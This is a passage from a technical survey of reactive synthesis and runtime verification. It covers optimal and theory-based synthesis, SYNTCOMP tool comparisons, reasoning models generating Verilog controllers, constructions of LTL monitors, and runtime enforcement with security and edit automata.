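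When a conjunction of goals is unrealizable, an agent might still achieve some of them. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with five rooms to visit. One path is sure to lead to room 1, while on the other the environment decides whether the robot reaches rooms 2 and 3 or rooms 4 and 5. If the robot must guarantee specific goals in advance, it can guarantee only room 1. If only the number of goals counts, the second path is better because it always achieves two. A third, "incremental" variant also improves the plan during the run whenever the environment's moves allow a better guarantee.

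All three variants are 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTLf synthesis. On 1,145 unrealizable conjunctions with a 300-second limit, the method that guarantees a fixed set of goals solved 1,060, and three versions of the goal-counting methods solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Counting goals is harder because many different sets of goals may reach a given number. For example, 16 goals can be chosen from 20 in 4,845 ways. Counting guaranteed more than the fixed set on only 16 problems, so the best fixed set was usually as good on these benchmarks.

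### Numbers and other data

All these methods use propositions that are either true or false, but a specification may need to compare temperatures or bank balances. LTL modulo theories replaces propositions with statements from a theory such as integer arithmetic, for instance x < 0. In some versions, specifications can also refer to a variable's previous value.

Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give an example in which the environment chooses an integer x and the system then chooses an integer y:

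G((x < 0 → X(y ≥ x)) ∧ (x ≥ 0 → y < x)).

The environment can defeat every controller by playing x = −1 and then x = 1. At the second step, the system would need both y ≥ 1 and y < 1. But if a tool replaces the four comparisons with four unrelated propositions, this formula becomes realizable, because the system can make "y ≥ x" and "y < x" true at the same time.

The remedy is a loop that resembles lazy synthesis:

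1. Replace the comparisons with propositions and run an ordinary LTL synthesis tool.
2. Check whether actual numbers can produce every move of the resulting strategy.
3. If they can, stop. Otherwise, add a formula that is always true of the numbers and excludes the impossible move, then repeat.

Here, the first addition could be G ¬(y ≥ x ∧ y < x). Additions can also relate different steps. If the environment must make x smaller at every step, the specification is realizable, because x can never become positive after it has been negative. The Boolean version must include the fact that if x < 0 now and x falls at the next step, then x < 0 at the next step too. Rodríguez and colleagues call such additions reactive tautologies and compare them to the helper properties in safety proofs.

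The Boolean controller decides only which comparisons should be true, so a separate step has to find values for y. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, construct in advance functions that compute these values from the inputs and the Boolean controller's choice. This produces a deterministic program that needs no solver while it runs. Related work uses the same logic to build shields.

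The loop may never end, as *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a lift in a building with no top or bottom floor. The environment sets a target floor and closes the door, and the controller can then move the lift one floor per step. The lift must reach the target infinitely often and never move with the door open, assuming the door keeps opening and closing.

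The first abstraction records only whether the lift is below, at or above the target. If the lift is below the target and moves up, it may reach the target or remain below it. The abstract environment can choose "still below" every time, so the specification appears unrealizable. The tool compares this strategy with the real lift and finds a contradiction when the target is one floor up. The tool can add the statement "the target is at most one floor above", but then the abstract environment can keep the target more than one floor away forever. Adding "at most two floors" leads to the same problem, and so on without end.

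They solve this by also refining the abstraction with liveness properties. The tool detects that the loop "while the lift is below the target, move up one floor" must end, and adds a condition that forces the abstract game to leave that loop eventually. Synthesis succeeds after the tool adds a second such condition for moving down. Another technique detects in advance that a number which keeps falling must eventually pass below any fixed limit, so the lift example needs no refinement.

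On benchmarks with integer arithmetic, the tool synthesized almost twice as many controllers or environment strategies as the best earlier tool. Each round of refinement calls an ordinary LTL synthesis tool, so faster LTL synthesis tools make this tool faster too. Křetínský and colleagues report that it already uses SemML.

No refinement method can succeed on every specification. A formula that compares each value with the previous one can require a variable to go up or down by one and can test whether it is zero. Such formulas can describe the run of any computer program, so an algorithm that always decided their realizability could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The loop of Rodríguez and colleagues always ends if the formula never compares values from different steps, or if every variable has a bounded range, as is common in embedded systems. In other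 cases, a tool that has been refining for hours may finish in the next round or never.

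## How well do synthesis tools and reasoning models perform?

The usual test for synthesis tools is SYNTCOMP, an annual competition that began in 2014. Its founders hoped to bring synthesis closer to industry, which had adopted model checking but not synthesis (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022, *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*). In 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model solved more of the competition's problems than any specialised tool had in the 2025 contest.

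### The competition

Participants submit some of the problems in the competition's LTL track, and the organisers take others from published papers or generate them automatically. The problems include hardware components, video games for programmable chips and an endless version of tic-tac-toe. The input language, TLSF, can describe a family of specifications with a parameter, such as the number of clients. When a family is too easy for more than one tool, the organisers add larger instances. In 2021, the formulas ranged from 23 to 330,512 characters, with a median of 896.

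In one contest, tools only have to decide whether each formula is realizable. In the other, they must also produce a circuit for each realizable formula. Tools have an hour per problem, and the rules allow no wrong answers. The organisers model-check all the circuits except a handful that are too large, which they assume are correct.

A second ranking rewards small circuits. If a tool's circuit has size s and a reference circuit has size r, the tool scores

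2 − log₁₀((s + 1)/(r + 1)).

A circuit as large as the reference earns 2 points, and one ten times as large earns about 1.

Strix won the LTL track every year from 2018 until it left the competition in 2023. In 2025, ltlsynt came first, solving 1,297 of 1,586 problems, and SemML came second with 1,295, according to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a study of reasoning models described below. That margin is weak evidence of which tool was better. Křetínský and colleagues, who develop SemML, report that ltlsynt had not changed since 2024 and that some new problems triggered an easily fixed crash in SemML. SYNT (2026), the programme of the workshop linked to the competition, scheduled the 2026 results for 25 July, but the comparisons below all use the 2025 problems.

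### SemML 2.0

In April 2026, Křetínský and colleagues tested SemML 2.0 and three other tools on 1,585 of these problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The three tasks were deciding realizability, producing a Mealy machine and producing a circuit. The last column of the table gives the average size score for the circuits.

| Tool | Realizability | Mealy machine | Circuit | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
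| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not available | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

All four tools solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds, and no tool solved another 128. That leaves 533 problems that can distinguish the tools, so a lead of a few dozen is more significant than it seems. The size score covers only the problems that a tool solved, so failing on hard problems does not lower it.

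SemML 2.0 produced 102 more circuits than its predecessor, mainly because it is better at turning a winning strategy into a circuit. A fast mode that skips the most computationally intensive minimisation steps produced 1,392 circuits, but their average score fell to 1.59.

ltlsynt decided 43 problems that SemML 2.0 did not. Some are arbiters in which the whole state space matters, so partial exploration cannot help. Others ask the controller to copy each input e_i to the output s_(i+1), for i up to some large number. ltlsynt recognises this correspondence in the formula and never builds the automaton, which would be astronomically large. Together the two tools decided 1,455 problems.

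### A reasoning model that writes Verilog

Neural networks had produced circuits from LTL before. In 2021, researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate formulas directly into logic gates. In 2023 they trained one to repair faulty circuits, and in 2024 a solver called NeuroSynt combined a network with symbolic tools. These networks were small and trained specifically for synthesis.

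Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, in *Natural Synthesis*, used two commercial reasoning models without further training, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their method is a loop:

1. The model reads the TLSF specification, without its title, description or comments, and writes a module in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design. If it judges the specification unrealizable, it writes a strategy for the environment instead, with inputs and outputs swapped.
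2. Conventional tools translate the module into a circuit, and the model checker nuXmv checks it with IC3, for up to ten minutes.
3. If nuXmv finds a counterexample, the model receives it with an instruction to repair the module.

For a realizable specification, nuXmv can check each guarantee separately under all the assumptions, so the model also learns which guarantee it broke.

One of the problems is a completion detector for 27 clients. Its output may come on only after every client has signalled since the last time it was on, and it must come on eventually if they all do. The Verilog solution amounts to three lines:

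```
next         =  seen or finished            (bit by bit)
allFinished  =  every bit of next is 1
seen         =  all zeros if allFinished, otherwise next
```

Here "finished" holds the 27 inputs of the current step and "seen" is a 27-bit register. A Mealy machine for the same task needs a separate state for every set of clients that may have signalled so far, except the full set, which makes 2^27 − 1 states (over 134 million). Schmitt and colleagues consider short notation a key part of their method because it leaves the model more room to try out and refine solutions.

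The table shows how many of the 1,586 problems each model had solved after each round, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

GPT-5.5 ultimately solved 92 per cent of the problems, compared with ltlsynt's 82 per cent in the competition. Its 1,392 first-attempt successes were split fairly evenly between controllers (640) and environment strategies (752).

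Almost all of this ability depends on reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while working towards its answer. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems at the first attempt without reasoning tokens, 911 with about 1,000 tokens per problem, 1,287 with about 3,450, and 1,378 with about 5,300. The highest setting used about 6,900 tokens per problem and solved only 14 more.

### An earlier study with GPT-5

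Two months earlier, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) had reported a less favourable result. Of the 433 problems in the 2025 set that the competition marks as realizable, ltlsynt solved 396 and GPT-5 solved 229. The comparison table in *Natural Synthesis* lists GPT-5's score as 229 out of 1,586, which makes its success rate appear to be 14 per cent instead of 53 per cent.

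GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, at a medium reasoning setting, with at most 16,384 output tokens and no counterexamples. It wrote its solutions in SMV, the input language of nuXmv. When it had to write AIGER instead, a format that lists individual logic gates, it solved only 150 problems, and 145 of its answers contained syntax errors. Egolf and colleagues also let Qwen, a much smaller open model, retry for ten minutes without feedback on its errors. It often repeated the same mistake, and it solved 50 problems in SMV.

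Only 40 of GPT-5's 204 failures in SMV were answers proven to violate the formula. It ran out of tokens on 72 problems and made syntax errors on 51, and the model checker ran out of time on the other 41 answers. Egolf and colleagues counted those 41 as failures, but they counted 42 ltlsynt circuits that the model checker could not finish checking as solved, because ltlsynt's algorithm guarantees correctness. This is defensible, but if only model-checked solutions count, the score is 354 to 229.

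Schmitt and colleagues attribute their better result to including unrealizable specifications, using Verilog, returning counterexamples and allowing more reasoning. Judging by their own figures, counterexamples and extra reasoning seem to have mattered less than they imply. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems before it saw any counterexample. Even at its medium setting, it solved 81 per cent of the problems with about 3,450 reasoning tokens each, while GPT-5 solved 53 per cent of its set with about 8,900 output tokens per problem. Schmitt and colleagues also do not list the newer model as a cause. The newer model and the change of language probably explain most of the gap, but neither study ran both models in the same language, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

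LTL was also GPT-5's weakest area. Egolf and colleagues tested three other kinds of synthesis, in which the program is usually a short expression or function:

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that fit a given grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 |

### Is the comparison fair?

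*Natural Synthesis* appeared a month after SemML 2.0 but compares its models only with the tools of the 2025 competition. SemML 2.0 produced 1,375 circuits in its standard mode and 1,392 in its fast mode. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt, so its lead falls from 95 over the competition tools to 17 over SemML 2.0's standard mode, and it ties with the fast mode. After two repairs, GPT-5.5 leads the standard mode by 92 and the fast mode by 75. These differences are only approximate because SemML 2.0 had half the competition's time limit and ran on different computers.

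The models had a harder task on unrealizable formulas, because they had to supply an environment strategy that passed the model checker, while tools in the competition only have to report that the formula is unrealizable. If deciding realizability is enough, SemML 2.0 solves 1,412 problems, and SemML 2.0 and ltlsynt together come within 12 problems of GPT-5.5's final score. However, GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6.1-sol, the model that wrote helper properties for NVIDIA's designs, and newer models may well do better.

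Symbolic tools and reasoning models cannot be compared on equal computing resources, because the symbolic tools run on ordinary processors and OpenAI does not disclose what its models run on. In the tests by Egolf and colleagues, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average for a problem it solved, while GPT-5 took 107 seconds and cost about nine US cents per problem. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting needs about four minutes for a hard problem. This is well within the competition's one-hour limit, but there is little reason to pay for the model on the 924 problems that every symbolic tool solves in seconds.

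The problems are also public, and some come from published papers, so the models may have seen them or their solutions during training. Removing titles and comments helps only partly, because revealing signal names such as "allFinished" remain. GPT-5.5's sharp drop to 123 without reasoning tokens suggests that it was not simply reproducing memorized solutions, but it may still have done better on familiar problems. This concern doesn't apply to SemML's guidance, because it was learned from artificial formulas. Newly written specifications would test the reasoning models better.

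A model's answer also isn't guaranteed to be correct until a model checker has proved it, and the checker can run out of time. Schmitt and colleagues report that this happened on a significant fraction of the unsolved problems, so the models may have solved more than their scores show. The checker can also accept a machine that simply stops, because a machine with no infinite traces satisfies every formula. Egolf and colleagues therefore used nuXmv to confirm that each machine could always take another step. They also ran two copies of each SMV machine on the same inputs to check that it was deterministic.

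If a reasoning model fails to find a controller, the formula may still be realizable. A complete symbolic algorithm would determine whether it is, given enough time and memory.

### One module for any number of clients

A synthesis tool normally produces a circuit for a fixed number of clients, so adding a client means running the tool again. A Verilog module can instead take the number of clients, n, as a parameter. For example, replacing 27 with n throughout the completion detector makes it work for any n. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a module exists for a given specification, or whether a given module is correct for every n.

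Schmitt and colleagues found 57 families in the competition's problems and asked the models for one module per family. They model-checked each module at different values of n, up to the largest in the competition. Over three runs, GPT-5.5's modules passed for an average of 35.7 families, with or without counterexamples. Gemini's passed for an average of 35.0 without counterexamples and 38.3 with them.

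These modules may still fail for a larger n, since the checks covered only finitely many sizes. An engineer who needs a particular size can check the module at that size if the model checker can handle it.

Leaving the parameter n open seems to make the task only slightly harder. When n was fixed at the largest value in the competition, GPT-5.5 solved 41.0 of the 57 problems on average and Gemini 38.3. ltlsynt and the older SemML solved 19 each, so the models' advantage was much greater here than on the whole benchmark. The comparison again did not include SemML 2.0.

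### From English to a circuit

Schmitt and colleagues wrote English descriptions of the same 57 problems at their largest sizes. They had Gemini produce Verilog both directly from each description and by first translating it into a TLSF specification. Translating an informal description into a formal one is called autoformalization. They used Spot to check whether each translation was equivalent to the original specification. The table gives averages over three runs.

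| Outcome of the translation | Number out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Still not valid TLSF after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Equivalent to the original | 9.3 |
| Not equivalent to the original | 8.7 |
| No verdict within 30 minutes | 26.3 |

Spot confirmed equivalence for only about one translation in six, and nearly half of the translations received no verdict. A translation that is not equivalent may still be reasonable, because an English description can have more than one reading.

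The circuits did better than these figures suggest. Of the 57 modules, 30.0 satisfied the original specification when generated from a translated one, and 31.7 did when Gemini wrote Verilog directly from English. Some translations with syntax errors still led to correct modules, apparently because the model could still interpret them. Attempts to repair the syntax sometimes changed the meaning, so the team used Gemini's first translation for synthesis without correcting its errors.

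Writing the formula first did not improve the circuits, but it gives an engineer something to inspect and check the circuit against. Most engineers who start from English would have no other formula to use. On average, 33.7 modules per run satisfied the specification that Gemini had written, but only 25.7 were also proved to satisfy the original.

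## How does a formula become a monitor?

A monitor reads the trace of a running system and reports violations, leaving their correction to a shield. The difficulty is that LTL judges infinite traces, while a running system has produced only finitely many steps so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. In their semantics, called LTL3, a formula φ has one of these values on a finite trace u:

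- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no continuation satisfies φ, so that u is a bad prefix;
- undecided, in all other cases.

If φ is true on u in this sense, u is a good prefix. In an example from C++ programming, the formula ¬spawn U init requires that no thread start before the program has finished initialising. The verdict becomes permanently true if init comes first, and permanently false if a thread starts first. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to output true or false before either event, and could turn out to be wrong.

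The verdict on a conjunction does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. After two simultaneous requests and no grant, for example, each of the arbiter's formulas is undecided, but their conjunction is false. Bauer and his co-authors concluded that no definition could build LTL3 up from the parts of a formula. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) gives a definition that does this by assigning sets of traces to the parts instead of verdicts.

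### From automata to a monitor

The construction of Bauer and colleagues has six steps:

1. Translate φ and ¬φ into two Büchi automata, as for model checking.
2. For each state, check whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace from there, and delete the states from which it accepts none.
3. Treat both as automata on finite traces in which every remaining state accepts. If the first automaton has no run on a finite trace, the trace is a bad prefix. If the second has none, it is a good prefix.
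4. Make both automata deterministic by tracking the set of states that each could be in.
5. Run the two side by side. The verdict is false if the first set is empty, true if the second is empty, and undecided otherwise.
6. Merge states that behave alike, which gives the smallest deterministic monitor for φ.

Step 4 is much simpler than the conversion that synthesis needs, because the monitor reads only finite traces. But steps 1 and 4 can each cause exponential growth, so a formula of length n can produce a monitor with 2^(2^O(n)) states, and some formulas need doubly exponentially many. A program can avoid the exponential growth in step 4 by storing only the current sets of states and computing the next ones as the trace arrives.

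For the two-client arbiter with the one-step deadline, the automaton for φ can use the states of the safety game, which are the sets of due clients. Step 2 of the construction deletes {1, 2} because no legal step can follow it. The automaton for ¬φ can always stay in its initial state, from which it can still accept a later violation, so the monitor never outputs true. The finished monitor has three undecided states, ∅, {1} and {2}, and a final state for the verdict false.

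The monitor moves between the undecided states as in the game. It goes to the final state if a step contains both grants, lacks a grant that is due, or contains two requests and no grant. On the trace from the first section, the monitor runs as follows:

| Step | Inputs | Outputs | State after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r1, r2 | g1 | {2} | undecided |
| 1 | none | g2 | ∅ | undecided |
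| 2 | r1 | none | {1} | undecided |
| 3 | none | none | final state | false |

### The same states in a game

The monitor's undecided states are exactly the winning region of the arbiter's safety game when there are two clients, but not when there are three. With three clients, the undecided states are ∅, {1}, {2} and {3}. The monitor starts in ∅, which is undecided because the specification would hold if the clients never requested anything. The winning region is empty because no arbiter can satisfy the specification if all three clients make requests simultaneously, but the monitor reports false only when those requests arrive.

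*Monitoring Realizability* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2011) splits the undecided verdict in two. The verdict is "realizable" if the system can still ensure that the formula holds, and "unrealizable" if the environment can force a violation. The three-client arbiter would get "unrealizable" before its first step, which points to a mistake in the specification.

A verdict of "unrealizable" later in a run points to a fault in the system. In the paper's example, a car's ignition controller must charge a coil before it emits a spark, and it may start charging only immediately after an ignition request. If it fails to charge then, no spark can follow unless the driver requests ignition again. An LTL3 monitor stays undecided, since the driver may well try again. The finer monitor reports "unrealizable" at once, because no correct controller would depend on a second request. If the second attempt succeeds,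 the verdict returns to "realizable". Building this monitor requires constructing a deterministic parity automaton and solving its parity game, so it takes about as much preparation as synthesis.

### Formulas that never get a verdict

The unbounded formula G(r1 → F g1) stays undecided on every finite trace, because any such trace can continue so that every request is eventually granted or so that some request never is. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an ugly prefix if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. Even the empty trace is an ugly prefix for G(r1 → F g1), so the formula is not monitorable.

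The deadline version, G(r1 → g1 ∨ X g1), is monitorable because any finite trace becomes a bad prefix when followed by a step with a request and no grant, then another step with no grant. The monitor still never outputs true, so its verdict remains inconclusive however long the system runs correctly.

Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from the collection behind the specification patterns. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and could never reach a verdict. That fits the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, in which response was the most common pattern. The monitors for the other 54 each had about as many states as the formula had symbols, so the doubly exponential bound was not a problem in practice.

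Monitorability is a weak guarantee. Adding mutual exclusion to G(r1 → F g1) gives a conjunction with no ugly prefix, because any finite trace can be extended to a violation by giving both grants at once. But its monitor detects only violations of mutual exclusion, so client 1 can wait forever without a report. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a monitor that reports every violation or one that reports every satisfaction. The conjunction does not meet this definition. The first work on monitorability for logics with real-time constraints appeared only in 2025.

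A fourth verdict can make unbounded formulas more useful. RV-LTL, another proposal by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, replaces "undecided" with the verdict that would apply if the run ended now. For the response formula, this is "presumably false" while a client waits and "presumably true" otherwise. The idea suits tasks that end. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use it for software agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, where an unanswered trigger stays open until the session is over and then counts as a failure. It works less well for endless runs, such as Amjad and colleagues' example of a flashing light that must be on infinitely often. Since G F p over a finite trace means only that p holds at the last step, the presumptive verdict changes each time the light turns on or off.

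### Rewriting the formula

A monitor can also work directly on the formula. After each step, it replaces the formula with what the rest of the trace must satisfy, a technique known as progression. The synthesis tools Strix and SemML label their states in a similar way. With φ′ for the result of rewriting φ, the main rules are:

```
p        becomes   true if p holds in this step, otherwise false
X φ      becomes   φ
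G φ      becomes   φ′ ∧ G φ
φ U ψ    becomes   ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ))
```

On a step with neither spawn nor init, the formula ¬spawn U init becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬spawn U init)), which simplifies to the original formula. On a step with init, the formula becomes true ∨ (…), which simplifies to true.

Progression is easy to implement and needs no automaton. Without simplification, though, the formula can grow exponentially, and how well the monitor simplifies also affects its verdicts. Suppose both arbiter clients have just made requests and neither was granted. The remaining formula is g1 ∧ g2 ∧ φ, where φ contains G ¬(g1 ∧ g2). This is a contradiction, but a simplifier that applies only the laws of propositional logic misses it because it treats the G formula as an atomic proposition. The monitor then reports the violation one step late.

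Amjad and colleagues proved, using the proof assistant Isabelle to check the proof, that progression agrees exactly with LTL3 if the simplifier detects every contradiction and tautology. Such a simplifier needs a lot of computation because it has to solve LTL satisfiability. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), exact three-valued evaluation is PSPACE-complete, whereas a simpler semantics that misses some contradictions and tautologies takes polynomial time.

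### Formulas about the past

In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu (2002) wrote requirements with operators that refer only to the past, so checking them did not require reasoning about the future. They checked each requirement at every step. This amounts to checking G p ("always p"), where p is a past formula, which is the canonical form of a safety property.

The main operator is "since". The formula φ S ψ holds if ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that. To compute it, a monitor only has to remember the formula's value from the previous step, because φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago.

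The earlier requirement that every data access follow an authentication, with a new one after each logout, becomes access → (¬logout S auth). Its monitor needs one stored bit, b, which starts as false:

```
b := auth or (not logout and b)
if access and not b then report a violation
```

| Step | Event | New value of b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | auth | true | no violation |
| 1 | access | true | no violation |
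| 2 | logout | false | no violation |
| 3 | access | false | violation |
| 4 | auth | true | no violation |

After the violation at step 3, the monitor keeps judging later accesses. An LTL3 monitor for the same requirement would stay at false forever.

The general algorithm stores two bits for each subformula, one for the current step and one for the previous step. A formula with nine subformulas therefore needs 18 bits, however long the trace is. The work per step is proportional to the size of the formula.

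If a monitor starts in the middle of a run, it must be initialized with an assumption about the earlier steps. If the user had already logged in, b is wrongly false and the next access causes a false alarm. Havelund and Roşu also provide a weak version of "since", which also holds if φ has been true at every observed step. With this version, the monitor accepts the access, but it would also accept one by a user who never logged in.

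### Margins for physical signals

For signals such as distance and speed, a monitor can report the robustness margin of signal temporal logic instead of a bare verdict. Suppose a robot must slow down to below 0.5 metres per second within two seconds whenever something comes closer than two metres:

G[0,3](d < 2 → F[0,2](v < 0.5)).

The margin of the implication at any moment is the larger of d − 2 and the largest value of 0.5 − v over the next two seconds. The table has one reading per second, and v is 0.4 at second 4 and 0.3 at second 5.

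| Second | d | v | d − 2 | Largest 0.5 − v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

G takes the smallest margin, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.1. The robot slowed down in time, but only just.

The monitor can compute bounds on the margin before it has all the readings. At second 2, it can establish only that the margin for that second is at least −0.2. The reading at second 4 shows that that margin is exactly 0.1.

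The sign of the result is more reliable than its size, because the formula compares metres with metres per second. If the speed were in centimetres per second, the margin at second 2 would be 10 and the smallest margin would be 0.4, at second 1. Someone has to choose scales for the signals before ranking runs by their margins.

### Events that carry data

In propositional LTL, every new user or client needs its own propositions. First-order temporal logic uses events with parameters instead, such as access(u) for an access by user u, so a single formula can cover everyone:

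∀u. G(access(u) → (¬logout(u) S auth(u))).

The stored bit b becomes a table of logged-in users. At each step, the monitor removes the users who log out and adds those who authenticate. MonPoly, a monitor developed at ETH Zurich, uses such tables. Its formulas can also include time limits, such as "within the last hour". Every table must stay finite, so a formula cannot collect "all users who have never logged in" from an unlimited supply of names. Any operator about the future must also have a deadline.

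Memory is no longer constant, since the table grows with the number of users. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) compares two monitors for a first-order version of LTL, one based on automata and the other on progression, on random traces of 100 steps. The progression monitor could accumulate a lot of redundant information, though for one of the formulas both monitors tended to grow over time.

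Monitoring is harder still when formulas compare numbers. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTLf with linear arithmetic within and between steps. Monitoring is undecidable in general for this logic, for the same reason as synthesis with numbers, but the paper identifies classes of formulas for which it is decidable. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by computing each comparison from the current event and stored counters, then treating the result as an ordinary proposition. As a result, the monitor may detect a contradiction between two comparisons later than it could.

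### Earlier verdicts from assumptions and predictions

Without knowledge of the system, a monitor can never output true for G ¬e, "no error ever occurs", because an error might occur at the next step. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system that runs normally for a while, emits either r or e exactly once, and then runs normally forever. A monitor with this model can output true as soon as r appears. It follows the same rule as in LTL3 but considers only the continuations that the model allows.

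A monitor that uses a model of the system can reach a verdict even on the unbounded response formula G(r1 → F g1). Suppose the model says that an arbiter never grants anything after a fault signal. If the signal appears while client 1 is waiting, the formula is false. With a complete model of the two-state arbiter that serves both clients fairly, the formula is true before the first step, because constructing the monitor includes all the work of model checking. Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, develops monitors that combine a specification with a model. Their early verdicts can be wrong if the model is wrong, but an observation that the model cannot produce exposes the error.

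*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "predictive" monitoring, which are using the program to predict how the current run may continue and inferring from one run what else could have happened. If two independent threads perform actions a and b in that order, the scheduler could equally have run b first, so a harmless run can reveal a fault that another schedule would trigger. Leucker writes the requirement in a logic that cannot distinguish such orderings, and his monitor gives them all the same verdict. But the monitor's size can grow as a tower of exponentials with the nesting of "until" operators.

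### Missing and damaged observations

Some events may also be hidden from a monitor. Bollig then requires a verdict to hold for every run that fits the observations. Some hidden faults can still be detected through their consequences. In one of his examples, a visible signal r always follows a hidden error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long, so the monitor always detects the error eventually but not within any fixed time. In another, faulty and healthy runs produce identical observations, so no monitor can distinguish them.

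Assumptions can fill some of the gaps. In a dissertation on monitoring under uncertainty, Kallwies notes that they often make results more accurate when sensors fail or give inexact readings. For example, if the sensor for g1 fails at a step where g2 holds, and the arbiter is known never to issue both grants at once, then g1 must be false.

Observations can also arrive damaged. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes come out of order, and lost telemetry from drones has caused spurious readings that forced engineers to adjust monitors by hand. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, cite both cases. They introduce a logic for stating which properties are immune to four kinds of damage: loss, reordering, repetition and corruption. The arbiter's formulas differ a good deal in this respect:

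| Damage | Effect on mutual exclusion | Effect on the one-step deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A step is lost | may hide a violation | may hide a violation or cause a false alarm |
| Two neighbouring steps change places | none | may hide a violation or cause a false alarm |
| A step appears twice | none | may cause a false alarm |
| A step has wrong contents | may hide a violation or cause a false alarm | may hide a violation or cause a false alarm |

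Some losses are deliberate, because a monitor often receives only the events that seem relevant. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a paper on monitors for software agents, states that this is harmless exactly when any two histories that look the same to the monitor require the same verdict. Formulas that count steps can easily break this condition. If an approval is valid for six events and the filter discards diagnostic messages, the monitor counts only the remaining events and can treat an expired approval as still valid.

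## How does a formula become a shield?

A shield has to stop a violation before it takes effect, so it needs some control over the system as well as a view of its trace. The theory of runtime enforcement began with mechanisms that can only halt a program, then added ones that can hold back actions or insert new ones. A shield for a reactive system can't halt the system or delay its outputs, so it has to replace a wrong output within the same step.

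### Halting a program or editing its actions

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to break the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. One of his example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A two-state "security automaton" enforces this policy. A file read moves the automaton from the first state to the second, which has no transition for sending. The mechanism terminates any program that attempts a step for which the automaton has no transition.

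A monitor that works by halting the system can enforce only safety properties. It observes one run at a time, so it cannot enforce the absence of information leaks. It also has no access to future steps, so it must halt a run before it becomes unacceptable, even if later steps could repair it. It therefore cannot enforce the policy that no user is denied a resource forever, but Schneider notes that this policy becomes a safety property once it includes a maximum waiting time. Even then, halting is a poor remedy for a missed deadline, because a halted arbiter cannot grant the resource to anyone.

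*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studied mechanisms that can do more than accept an action or halt. It requires enforcement to be sound, meaning that every run the mechanism outputs satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that runs that already satisfy the property keep their meaning. If transparency means leaving good runs unchanged, a mechanism that can only accept an action or halt enforces exactly the safety properties, apart from some technical conditions. For instance, the empty run must satisfy the property, since otherwise halting at the start would violate it.

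An edit automaton can also suppress the program's actions and insert actions of its own. It can hold back a sequence of actions, respond to the program as if they had happened, and release them once the sequence is complete and acceptable. This lets it enforce "infinite renewal" properties, for which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program that does anything eventually performs an audit.

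Edit automata cannot enforce every liveness property. Suppose that a program must eventually close each resource it opens. It opens resources 1 and 2, closes 1, reopens 1, closes 2, reopens 2 and so on forever. The program satisfies the property, but at least one resource is always open after the first step, so the automaton never has a complete sequence to release. An automaton also cannot delay some actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a mechanism cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the real reply and then decide whether to send the email.

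### Correcting an output without delay

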